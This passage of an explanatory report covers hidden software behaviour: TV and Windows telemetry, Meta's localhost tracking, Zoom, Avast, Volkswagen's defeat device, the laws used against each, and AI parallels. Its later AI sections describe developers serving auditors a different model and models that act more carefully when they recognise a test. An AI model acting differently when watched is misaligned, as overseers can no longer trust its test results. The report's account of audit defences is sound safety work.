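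Vizio's general counsel also thought the settlement had set a new standard for the industry, but if it did, other manufacturers were slow to adopt it. ProPublica had reported in 2015 that Samsung and LG tracked only customers who switched the feature on. But in December 2025 Texas sued both companies, along with Sony, Hisense and TCL, for recording viewers without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). Samsung agreed to clear consent screens in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). LG has agreed to a pop-up explanation and a choice, according to FOX 26 Houston's *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection following Texas*. Anselmi tested Samsung and LG sets and found that they recognised content even when their owners used them only as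 a display for another device. Traffic to the recognition servers stopped when he opted out, so the opt-out was more effective than Superfish's.

### Windows 10 and its telemetry levels

Microsoft never hid that Windows 10, released in July 2015, sent it diagnostic data. Users could choose how much to send, with three levels at first and two, Basic and Full, from the spring of 2017. But bit-tech's *Microsoft pledges to do better for Windows 10 privacy* noted that only corporate customers could switch the reporting off entirely. The dispute was about what each level included and whether users could find out.

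The French data protection authority, CNIL, investigated Windows 10 after complaints in the press and from political parties, according to the law firm Hunton. It inspected the system seven times in the spring of 2016 and ordered Microsoft that July to comply with French law. It objected that even the lowest telemetry setting collected more data than Microsoft needed, that an "advertising ID" tracked people's browsing without their consent, and that the PIN protecting a user's account was too weak.

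Microsoft gave way on all three points. It cut the data collected at the Basic level by about half, blocked the most common PINs, and required users to decide whether to have the advertising ID before they could finish installing Windows. Jacob (2017) reported in *Windows 10* that CNIL closed the case in June 2017. If Windows could run properly on half the Basic data, much of the data originally collected was presumably not needed to keep it working.

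In January 2017, Microsoft introduced a web page where people could review and delete some of the data it held about them, including their search and location history (Microsoft, 2017). In April, 21 months after Windows 10 went on sale, it published what it called the first complete list of the data Windows 10 collected at the Basic level, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft publishes detailed list of data it collects in Windows 10*.

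The Dutch regulator was still dissatisfied, mainly with the Full level. Mackie (2017), in *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations*, reports that this level was on by default and collected which apps people used, their browsing in Microsoft's Edge browser, and parts of documents they handwrote with a stylus. Microsoft's documentation omitted some of the data Windows sent, including certain device identifiers, when users closed browser tabs, and which news articles they read. According to *The Netherlands Finds Microsoft in Violation of Privacy Law*, the regulator also found that an update might not keep the privacy settings a user had chosen.

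Russinovich could record and read what Sony's player sent, but the Dutch investigators needed one of Microsoft's internal tools to see what Windows sent. They could use the tool only for a limited time, and it did not capture anything sent during installation or start-up. They concluded that even technically advanced system operators could not trace what personal data Windows was collecting. Microsoft may well have had good security reasons for protecting this traffic from eavesdroppers, but as a result its customers had to rely on its documentation, which was incomplete.

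Microsoft disputed some findings, although Mackie thought its rebuttals mostly confirmed them. For example, Microsoft replied that it did collect the browsing data if the user pressed "Accept" on the set-up screen. That August, Microsoft (2017) had reported that 71 percent of customers were selecting Full, and took this as a sign of approval. Since Full was the default, the figure is weak evidence of what customers wanted. The 29 percent who did not choose Full are better evidence, because most of them must have changed the setting themselves.

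In April 2018 Microsoft agreed to further changes. The Dutch regulator later confirmed that Microsoft had kept its promises, but also found Windows collecting other data remotely, according to IT Pro's *Dutch data regulator warns Windows 10 still breaches user privacy*. The regulator passed the finding to its Irish counterpart, which supervises Microsoft in Europe.

Windows 10 does not belong in the same class as XCP, because Microsoft announced the collection, offered a choice of levels, and improved both the disclosure and the choices under pressure. Microsoft did conceal some of the collection by leaving it out of the description, but this kind of omission can easily happen without any intent to deceive. Many teams can add measurements to a system as large as Windows, and each has to remember to document them.

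### Meta's link between browser and app

In June 2025, researchers showed that Meta had been linking Android users' web browsing to their Facebook and Instagram accounts through a channel inside their phones. The researchers, who included Narseo Vallina-Rodriguez and Gunes Acar, were from IMDEA Networks in Madrid, Radboud University in the Netherlands and KU Leuven in Belgium.

Android and its browsers normally prevent apps from reading cookies, the small identifying files that websites store in a browser. Meta bypassed this protection using localhost, the address a device uses to send messages to itself. After someone opened Facebook or Instagram on an Android phone, the app kept running in the background and listened on certain ports, the numbered entry points for such messages. If that person then visited a site with the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that millions of sites embed to measure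 their advertising, the Pixel sent its cookie to those ports. The app forwarded the cookie to Meta along with the user's account identity. Meta's servers already had a record of the page visit under the same cookie, so Meta could now identify the visitor.

Users could not prevent this by clearing cookies, using private browsing mode or staying logged out of Facebook in the browser. The later versions carried the cookie inside the set-up messages of WebRTC, a video-call technology, where a browser's ordinary inspection tools did not show it. Website owners had not expected it either. In 2024, some asked on Meta's developer forum why the Pixel was contacting localhost and received no explanation. The Russian company Yandex had been using a similar method since 2017.

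Meta's script stopped sending the cookie on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published. The company said it had paused the feature while it talked to Google about "a potential miscommunication regarding the application of their policies". That is an odd description of a channel used mainly to get past the separation that Google's system enforces. Android users sued Meta in federal court in California the same month.

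### Zoom's web server and Avast's browsing data

Zoom also used localhost, but for convenience rather than tracking. Its Mac program installed a web server so that a link could open a meeting without the extra click that Apple's Safari browser had begun to require. In July 2019 the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that any website could use the server to pull a visitor into a call, with their camera on if they had kept the default setting. The server also remained after a user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall it. Leitschuh had warned the company in March. Zoom at first defended the server as a reasonable answer to a poor user experience, then removed it a day after he published his findings. Apple released its own update to delete the server from Macs whose owners no longer had Zoom and so would never receive Zoom's fix.

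The Czech company Avast made antivirus software that people installed partly to protect their privacy. Through its subsidiary Jumpshot, it sold records of the pages its users visited, with names removed but a lasting identifier for each device. In October 2019 the programmer Wladimir Palant showed that Avast's browser extensions sent the company far more browsing data than they needed. In January 2020 Motherboard and PCMag published leaked documents about Jumpshot's customers. Avast replied that the data could not identify anyone and that it had begun asking new users for consent the previous summer. Three days after the articles appeared, it announced that it would close Jumpshot.

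### The six cases on the four questions

| | Did the maker tell the user? | Where a user would see it? | Could the user refuse? | Did the maker disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier IQ | In general terms, in carriers' privacy policies | No | Not on HTC phones; on Samsung phones through a hard-to-find switch | The HTC version had no visible menus |
| Vizio | In the privacy policy, by late 2015 | Not before March 2016, and then for 30 seconds | Yes, in the settings | By a misleading name |
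| Windows 10 | Yes, but incompletely | Partly, during set-up | Only down to Basic on home computers | No, but users could not read what it sent |
| Meta | No | No | Only by giving up the apps or blocking the Pixel | Yes, in its later versions |
| Zoom | No | No | No, and deleting Zoom left the server in place | It ran unseen, but without technical cloaking |
| Avast | In its policies, as anonymised data | Not before it began asking for consent in 2019 | Yes, for those who found the setting | No, but it came with a product sold as protection |

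Whether the maker told users does little to distinguish the cases. In four of the six, a company could point to a sentence that covered at least part of what it did, and AT&T, Sprint and Microsoft all did so. Where that sentence appeared matters more, and only Windows 10 deserves even partial credit for its placement. Deliberate disguise was less common than the outcry might suggest. Carriers and television makers did not need it, because hardly anyone looks for a monitoring program on a new phone or reads a television's privacy policy.

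The companies that had told users least stopped sooner than Microsoft, which had disclosed the most. Meta halted its tracking on the day of publication and Zoom removed its server a day later, while Microsoft was still negotiating with regulators years after Windows 10 came out. Meta and Zoom could each delete a single mechanism that they had little hope of defending in public. Microsoft wanted to keep collecting diagnostic data, so it had to agree with several regulators, one after another, on how much it could collect and how to describe it.

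## How did Volkswagen cheat the test, and could an AI developer?

Volkswagen used hidden software to deceive the officials who tested its cars, whereas Sony BMG, Vizio and Meta hid things from the people who used their products. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States, including some Audis and Porsches, that cheated on emissions tests. Their engines kept nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, within the legal limit only during an official test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summary *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

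### How the engine recognised a test

Officials test a car on rollers that let its wheels turn while it stands still. The car follows a fixed speed schedule while instruments measure its exhaust. The main American schedule imitates town driving with frequent stops, and covers 17.77 kilometres in 1,877 seconds, an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the schedule so that anyone can repeat the test, which also lets carmakers program an engine to detect it.

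Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed Volkswagen's code. They worked from software and technical documents that circulate among people who tune cars for speed, and from software that Volkswagen itself supplied to repair shops. Bosch made the engine computer and apparently wrote all the code, while carmakers filled in the numerical settings for each model. The documents called the part that recognised tests the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. Its output was a single value, 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving, which it reached as follows:

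1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that nearly every start set the value to 1.
2. The software then tracked how far the car had gone and how long ago it had first passed a certain speed.
3. It compared the two figures with a set of stored profiles. Each profile gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could plausibly have covered by that moment in a particular official test.
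4. If the car strayed outside a profile even once, the software ruled out that test for good. After it had ruled out every profile, it changed the value to 0 and the engine switched to its road settings.

At the American test's average speed, a car covers just under six kilometres in ten minutes. A driver who joined a motorway might cover fifteen in that time, and the car would soon no longer match the software's profile of that test. However, the software also held profiles for faster tests. Two simpler triggers, based on the accelerator pedal and a count of engine revolutions, could also end the test mode.

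The number of profiles grew from five in 2007 to seven in 2009, and later to ten. Some of the later ones were loose, and one fitted ten different official tests. To stop the software from mistaking ordinary drives for tests, Volkswagen added a steering wheel check to three of the profiles. Nobody needs to steer on a rolling road, so if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled the profile out.

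Volkswagen called the two groups of settings the "dyno calibration" and the "road calibration", according to the EPA notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*. They differed in how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust it fed back into its intake. Feeding back more exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, and Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. On the road, Audi's larger engines used less of the urea solution that breaks down NOx in the exhaust, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

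Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of curves like these. It successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's software, usually in less than two minutes each, and found the test recognition in 406. In at least 247 versions, the result demonstrably changed the settings for recirculating exhaust. However, they built the program after others had exposed the trick, and it finds only tricks of this type.

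### What counts as a defeat device

American law calls such software a defeat device. The definition covers anything that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions for starting the engine, preventing damage or accidents, and emergency vehicles. A device can qualify even if it doesn't recognise a test. In the early 1990s, General Motors set some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, to cure a stalling problem. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so they missed the extra carbon monoxide. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

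Contag and colleagues found an even simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Standard tests are over by about then. The week before a German environmental group accused it, Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been literally true, since a timer doesn't detect whether a car is being tested.

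European and American law define a defeat device in nearly the same words, but a carmaker applying to sell a model in the United States must also list and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls (ICCT (2016) compares the two systems). Volkswagen therefore had to file incomplete applications to hide the software its test results depended on, and it did so year after year.

### How a road test exposed the cars

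European researchers had already found diesel cars emitting several times more NOx on the road than the limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to see how diesels sold in America performed, so it commissioned West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE. The centre had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to its own slides (CAFEE, 2019).

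Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars. They rented two and got the third from a private owner. They loaded each car with a portable gas analyser connected to its exhaust and drove it around California. The report called the cars A, B and C, but the university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two with the high readings were Volkswagens. These were A and B, which had the same engine but different systems for removing NOx. The legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the cars averaged:

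| NOx, grams per kilometre | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | not driven |
| San Francisco streets | not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Official test on a rolling road | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |

Vehicle A's worst run, in San Diego, reached 1.72 grams, 40 times the limit, though its soot filter was cleaning itself at the time, which raises emissions. Vehicle B also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle and averaged six times the limit.

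The bottom row of the table is the most damaging because it shows that the cars were not broken. California's laboratory measured both Volkswagens at about half the limit or less. Vehicle C came close to the limit everywhere except in the mountains, which weakened another possible excuse, that no diesel could stay clean on a real road.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that Vehicle B might have too small a catalyst or might be saving urea. They warned against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

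Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the date on the final report. When the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on a statement of facts that describes what those employees did next. Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company also issued a software update that it described as an improvement to the cars, but the update added the steering check, which made the cheating more precise.

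Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that continued to conceal the cheating. The next day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on a rolling road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but pretended he had only just found out. The EPA and California made the matter public on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

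Even then, the company admitted cheating only in its smaller engines. On 2 November it denied that its three-litre engines contained any forbidden software. On 19 November Audi representatives admitted that those engines had three undisclosed devices, and conceded under questioning that one was a defeat device.

### Who was deceived, and who knew

Volkswagen also deceived its buyers by advertising the cars as "clean diesel". A better notice to buyers might have solved the problem with Vizio's viewing data, but it would not have solved this one. Some drivers might have accepted more NOx in exchange for a bigger boot, but the people who breathe the exhaust had no say in the purchase. The regulator acted for them, and Volkswagen could not have sold the cars if it had told the regulator the truth.

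Buyers also had almost no chance of finding out. Russinovich could find Sony's rootkit on his own computer, but a Volkswagen owner would have needed a portable gas analyser and a reason to suspect the car. Even then, the readings would have shown high emissions but not their cause.

Many people inside the company knew. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's version of the software was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and could not be used in America as it stood. That autumn, engineers objected to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Another contentious meeting in October 2007 ended the same way.

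The steering check was added to fix a fault in the original design. The software treated each drive as a test until it had evidence otherwise, so it was very unlikely to fail an official test, but some cars stayed in test mode for too long on the road. In 2012 parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test settings were straining the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then proposed starting the cars in road mode and using the steering wheel to recognise a test more reliably. Some employees objected again, but a supervisor approved the change in April 2013.

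For nine years employees raised objections with their superiors, but the statement of facts records nobody telling a regulator until August 2015. This is evidence against the idea that a secret known to many engineers will leak by itself. The statement is limited as evidence because it mainly describes supervisors below the management board and does not settle what the board knew. But Volkswagen admitted the facts in it, in a case that cost the company 4.3 billion dollars in penalties (U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*), so the outline is not in serious doubt.

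### Leaderboards and specially tuned models

An AI developer could cheat a test in a similar way, and switching behavior for the test would be easier. Volkswagen's software had to infer from speed and distance that the car was in an official test. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives an account name or key with every request. If it knows which account belongs to the tester, it can send that account's questions to a different model.

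A developer could also openly enter a specially prepared model, and Meta came close to this in April 2025. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer, and the site ranks AI models by these votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. But Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after the Arena added it.

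Meta had mentioned the tuning in small print, and it told critics that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they tightened their rules. On the four questions used for the earlier cases, Meta did tell people, but not where most would see it. The episode is more like sending a specially prepared car to the test track than using a defeat device, because the model did not switch behaviour when a test began. Meta also did not mislead a regulator or need the ranking to sell anything.

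*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) then showed that the Arena had let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good, because each score depends partly on which questions and voters the variant happens to get. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine, and new votes after the release should reduce the part due to luck.

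The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. In its experiments, even limited extra data raised a model's result by up to 112 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. A developer with more of the data can therefore train a model to do well on the Arena without improving it much elsewhere. The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and replied that their policy on pre-release testing was public and open to any developer. The 112 per cent gain was on a related test, so it does not measure how far any company rose in the Arena's ranking.

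### Serving auditors a different model

The closest equivalent of Volkswagen's trick would be for an AI developer to give an auditor one model and customers another. Most research on this concerns fairness audits, which check, for example, whether a lender's software approves men and women at similar rates. The auditor submits real or invented applications and sees only the decisions.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes how a company could cheat. The company runs the auditor's questions through its real model and, if the model passes, returns the honest answers. If the model fails, the company looks for another model that passes and returns that model's answers instead. An auditor who has only the connection supplied for the audit cannot detect this, because the false answers can be perfectly consistent with each other, so passing the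 audit does not show that the product itself would pass.

The company can pass by changing only a few answers. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 100 men and 100 women, and allows their approval rates to differ by ten percentage points. The real model approves 60 men and 40 women. If the company turns ten of the women's rejections into approvals, it passes, and 190 of its 200 answers are still genuine. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes the company's best choice in general as the model that passes the audit while differing from the real one on the fewest answers.

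The same paper describes a defence for auditors. An auditor may have private data on similar cases that gives some idea of how an honest model would answer. The company can't see that data, and can only assume that its real model looks plausible to the auditor. If it has to change many answers to pass, the auditor may find the result implausible. This defence depends on secrecy, but Volkswagen's regulators had published their entire test.

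Auditors can also make the company commit to its answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a scheme in which the company must give the same answer if the auditor repeats a question. The auditor knows what general type of model the company uses, and she keeps asking questions until all the models of that type that fit the answers have nearly the same fairness score. The company would then gain almost nothing by switching to another of these models. But large language models are very flexible, and this is much harder to achieve with a flexible model, which could match every recorded answer and still behave differently on questions that nobody has asked.

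When an audit relies on a sample of the company's own records, the company may not need a second model to cheat. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company that picks the records can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes, even though the full data would fail. The paper advises auditors to choose the sample themselves and make it large, which leaves less room for manipulation. Statistical checks still missed some manipulated samples, especially when the company knew which checks to expect.

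To detect a swapped model, an auditor needs a second source of answers, such as those ordinary customers receive. The West Virginia team had a second source because they got their test cars from rental agencies and a private owner rather than from Volkswagen. An AI auditor could buy ordinary accounts under names the developer would not recognise, then send the same questions through those accounts and through the access provided for the audit, and compare the answers. If the two models gave different answers to one question in a hundred, 300 randomly chosen questions would reveal at least one difference about 95 per cent of the time. The same language model can answer a question differently each time, so in practice the auditor would have to ask each question several times and compare the spread of answers.

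A difference would not prove that the developer had cheated. It might have updated the model between the two sets of questions, or be testing a new version on some customers with a server-side flag. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent explanations for more than a year, and an AI developer would have more available. The evidence would also be harder to preserve. Contag and colleagues could study Volkswagen's code years later because repair shops and tuners' websites had copies, but customers have no copy of a model that runs only on its maker's servers. Investigators would probably need legal access to the company's records, or an employee willing to contradict the company's account.

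All four auditing papers examine what a company could get away with. They are not evidence that any AI developer has done it.

### Models that learn to notice tests

An AI model may also behave differently under test without anyone planning it. Test scenarios often look artificial, and developers train models on text that includes many descriptions of such tests. A model can learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use, and then act more carefully when a situation resembles a test. As with Volkswagen's cars, the results may be good in the laboratory and worse outside it.

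But the developer of a model that has learned to notice tests did not choose that behaviour or write code for it, and may be misled by the test results too. Volkswagen's engineers stored the profiles of official tests in the software, and their supervisors approved it knowing that the cars would fail without it. The company's guilty plea rested on that knowledge and on the lies told to conceal the cheating. A developer that deliberately trained a model to recognise tests and behave better in them would be doing what Volkswagen did, even though no engineer could point to the line of code responsible.

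AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Since 2025, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have reported in these documents that their models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks about seeming to be under test, a problem that remains unsolved.

The legal concept of a defeat device fits this case better than the word "cheating" because it concerns what a device does in normal use. It applied to General Motors even though the company was trying to fix a stalling engine. A regulator could reasonably worry about a model that is safe only under test, whatever its maker intended. The maker's honesty is a separate question that depends on what it does once it knows about the behaviour. If it publishes the good test results but omits that the model often recognised the tests, it is concealing something important, even though it never intended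 the behaviour.

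## What did regulators and courts do?

Regulators, prosecutors and customers have relied on laws about false advertising, spyware, wiretapping, data protection and air pollution, because neither American nor European law has a general rule against concealed software behaviour. These laws allow very different penalties. Sears paid nothing for collecting its customers' bank statements, whereas Volkswagen paid billions of dollars and two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

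### Deception and unfairness

The FTC brought most of the American cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition.

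The Sears case rested on deception alone. Sears had promised customers that they would take part "always on your terms and always by your choice", as the FTC noted, but had disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in the licence. A legal analysis on Mondaq called it striking that the FTC had acted against a company that had disclosed what it collected. Accurate disclosure in a licence is evidently no defence if the rest of the offer misleads. Sears paid no fine. Besides setting rules about consent screens, the FTC ordered Sears to tell customers whether any third party would use the data, according to eWeek's *Sears Settles FTC Spyware Charges*.

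In the Sony BMG case, the FTC applied both the deception and unfairness tests. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) treats the undisclosed copying limits and the player that monitored listening as deceptive. A clearer label on the disc would have cured that deception. The agency also considered it unfair to install software that exposed computers to attack and was unreasonably hard to remove, and a label would not have made that software safer.

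Sony BMG admitted no wrongdoing and paid the FTC no fine. According to the FTC, the company had to obtain consent before installing software, stop using the information it had already collected to market to customers, exchange the discs, and reimburse customers up to $150 for repairs to their computers. TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks* reported that the company also had to supply an uninstaller for two years.

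Lenovo paid the FTC nothing in their 2017 settlement. The settlement prohibits Lenovo from misrepresenting preloaded advertising software, according to the FTC's final announcement, and requires customers' consent before such software runs. Lenovo must also maintain a security programme for preloaded software for twenty years, with outside audits. It paid $3.5 million to 32 states that had sued under their own consumer laws (JD Supra). New Jersey's share was about $97,000, according to the state's Attorney General.

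The settlement awarded $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey but suspended $300,000 of New Jersey's share, so Vizio paid $2.2 million. A permanent court injunction also required Vizio to delete the viewing data it had collected before 1 March 2016 and to ask for consent in future, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vizio to pay millions in FTC settlement for spying on customers*.

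The FTC's three commissioners approved the Vizio settlement unanimously, but Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting chair, had reservations. She agreed that Vizio had deceived its customers but doubted that collecting viewing data without consent caused the "substantial injury" that an unfairness claim requires. If she was right, an unfairness claim covers Superfish, which left laptops open to attack, but may not cover a company that only collects data without consent. The FTC would then have to show that the company had said or omitted something misleading.

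Zoom's case, settled in 2020, came closer to punishing the mechanism itself. The FTC accused Zoom of acting unfairly by installing, without adequate notice, a web server that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser, and of deceiving users by leaving the server out of the update's release notes. It also accused Zoom of exaggerating its encryption. Zoom agreed to a twenty-year order requiring a security programme and regular outside assessments. The settlement required no payment, and two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because it did not help customers. Zoom's users obtained $85 million in a separate class action, mostly over other privacy and security complaints.

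The FTC imposed its harshest software order on Avast. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $16.5 million, to stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, and to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any algorithms derived from that data.

The FTC never brought a case against Carrier IQ, but in 2013 it acted against HTC over security flaws, including the logging code that had exposed text messages. HTC had to release patches and accept twenty years of outside assessments, but again there was no fine.

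The FTC's limited powers explain most of these small sums. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of obtaining refunds in court. It can, however, put a company under an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each later breach. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking a 2012 order.

State consumer laws can be much more severe. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, after a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. Some of the statements were about who could obtain Facebook users' data, an issue raised by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested up to 87 million profiles through a third-party app. Others were about hate speech and misinformation, so only part of the penalty relates to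 privacy.

*Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that jurors counted one violation for every person in the audience of each misleading statement. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) gives the total as 43,899,720 violations, which would come to $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. The judge ordered Meta to pay about $25 billion, or about $569 per violation, and the amount grows by 15 per cent a year until Meta pays.

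Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that the company had a strong basis for seeking a smaller penalty (*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026).

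### Spyware statutes

Starting in 2004, several American states passed anti-spyware laws. Texas's law allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per violation, and in November 2005 the state filed the first suit under it, against Sony BMG. Texas accused the label of hiding XCP's files, and a month later it added a claim that MediaMax was installed without consent.

These laws fit the XCP case better than Section 5 did because they prohibit concealment itself, but the penalties Sony BMG agreed to were small. In December 2006, Texas and California settled for $750,000 each and a group of other states settled for $4.25 million. BetaNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC Rootkit Case* (2007) counts 39 states in that group and notes that the label again admitted nothing. TV Technology reported that customers had bought about seven million of the discs, so the $5.75 million total comes to roughly 82 cents a disc.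 Halderman and Felten's figures for discs shipped are about twice TV Technology's sales figure, so the true amount per disc may be lower.

The statutes are also narrow. California's mainly covers listed acts done by "intentionally deceptive means", which would probably not include HTC's forgotten logging code or an incomplete description of telemetry. General computer-crime laws prohibit access without authorisation, but a software maker can argue that the customer authorised access by installing the program. In the 2025 trial against Google, described below, the jury rejected the claim under California's computer-access law but accepted two privacy claims.

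### Wiretap and privacy suits

Federal wiretap law prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication but usually allows it if one party consents. California requires the consent of all parties and lets each victim claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. Lawmakers wrote these laws with telephone eavesdropping in mind. Phone owners sued Carrier IQ and the phone makers under federal and state wiretap laws, and the companies settled for $9 million in 2016, before a jury decided whether the software had intercepted anything.

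In August 2025, a jury decided a case about Flo, a popular period-tracking app. Flo required new users to answer questions such as when their last period had started. Its programmers had built Meta's software development kit, a ready-made component, into the app, which sent Meta information about users' periods and pregnancies. Flo had told users it would keep this information confidential.

After two weeks of trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded the women's communications without consent. Meta asked Judge James Donato to overturn the verdict, but the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejects every request. It also describes the harm as a loss of control over private information, which exists even if the data is later anonymized. This is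 nearly the opposite of Ohlhausen's position on viewing data.

Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reports that the women's lawyer estimated at a later hearing that there could be 1.6 million claimants. One $5,000 award for each would total $8 billion, before any appeal. Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry avoided this risk by settling for a combined $59.5 million. Donato said in October 2026 that he would approve those settlements, though he cut the lawyers' fee request (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). The women's lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow, still gave no figure for Meta in their case summary, updated in June 2026.

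The Google case concerned a misleading setting called "Web & App Activity". When users turned it off, Google still collected data about their use of other companies' apps through analytics code inside those apps. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded $425.7 million to about 98 million users. Both successful claims required jurors to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026).

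The users had asked for $31 billion. Although the jury found Google's conduct highly offensive, it did not find that the company had acted with malice, and its foreperson said afterwards that the consent language "should be a little more obvious", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*.

In January 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg upheld the verdict but refused to make Google give up its profits from the data (Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026)). Around the end of August, he denied another request to set the verdict aside. Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). Neither this verdict nor the one against Meta has yet survived an appeal.

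### European consent rules

European law comes closest to regulating the software itself. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get the user's informed consent before it stores information on her device or reads information already there. The only exceptions are for what is needed to transmit a communication or strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The rule applies even if no one is harmed or deceived and the data doesn't identify anyone. People call it the cookie law, but it also applies to televisions and to programs that read files. When the European Union strengthened it in 2009, lawmakers added that people need protection from spying programs delivered on "CDs, CD-ROMs or USB keys", presumably with Sony BMG in mind.

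National authorities enforce the rule. France's CNIL has used it most aggressively, fining Google €100 million in 2020, €150 million in 2021 and €325 million in September 2025. The last fine also covered advertisements that Google placed among people's emails. A company that goes on to use personal data must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. In 2024, the Czech authority fined Avast 351 million crowns (about €14 million) under the GDPR for passing browsing data to Jumpshot.

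### Environmental and criminal law

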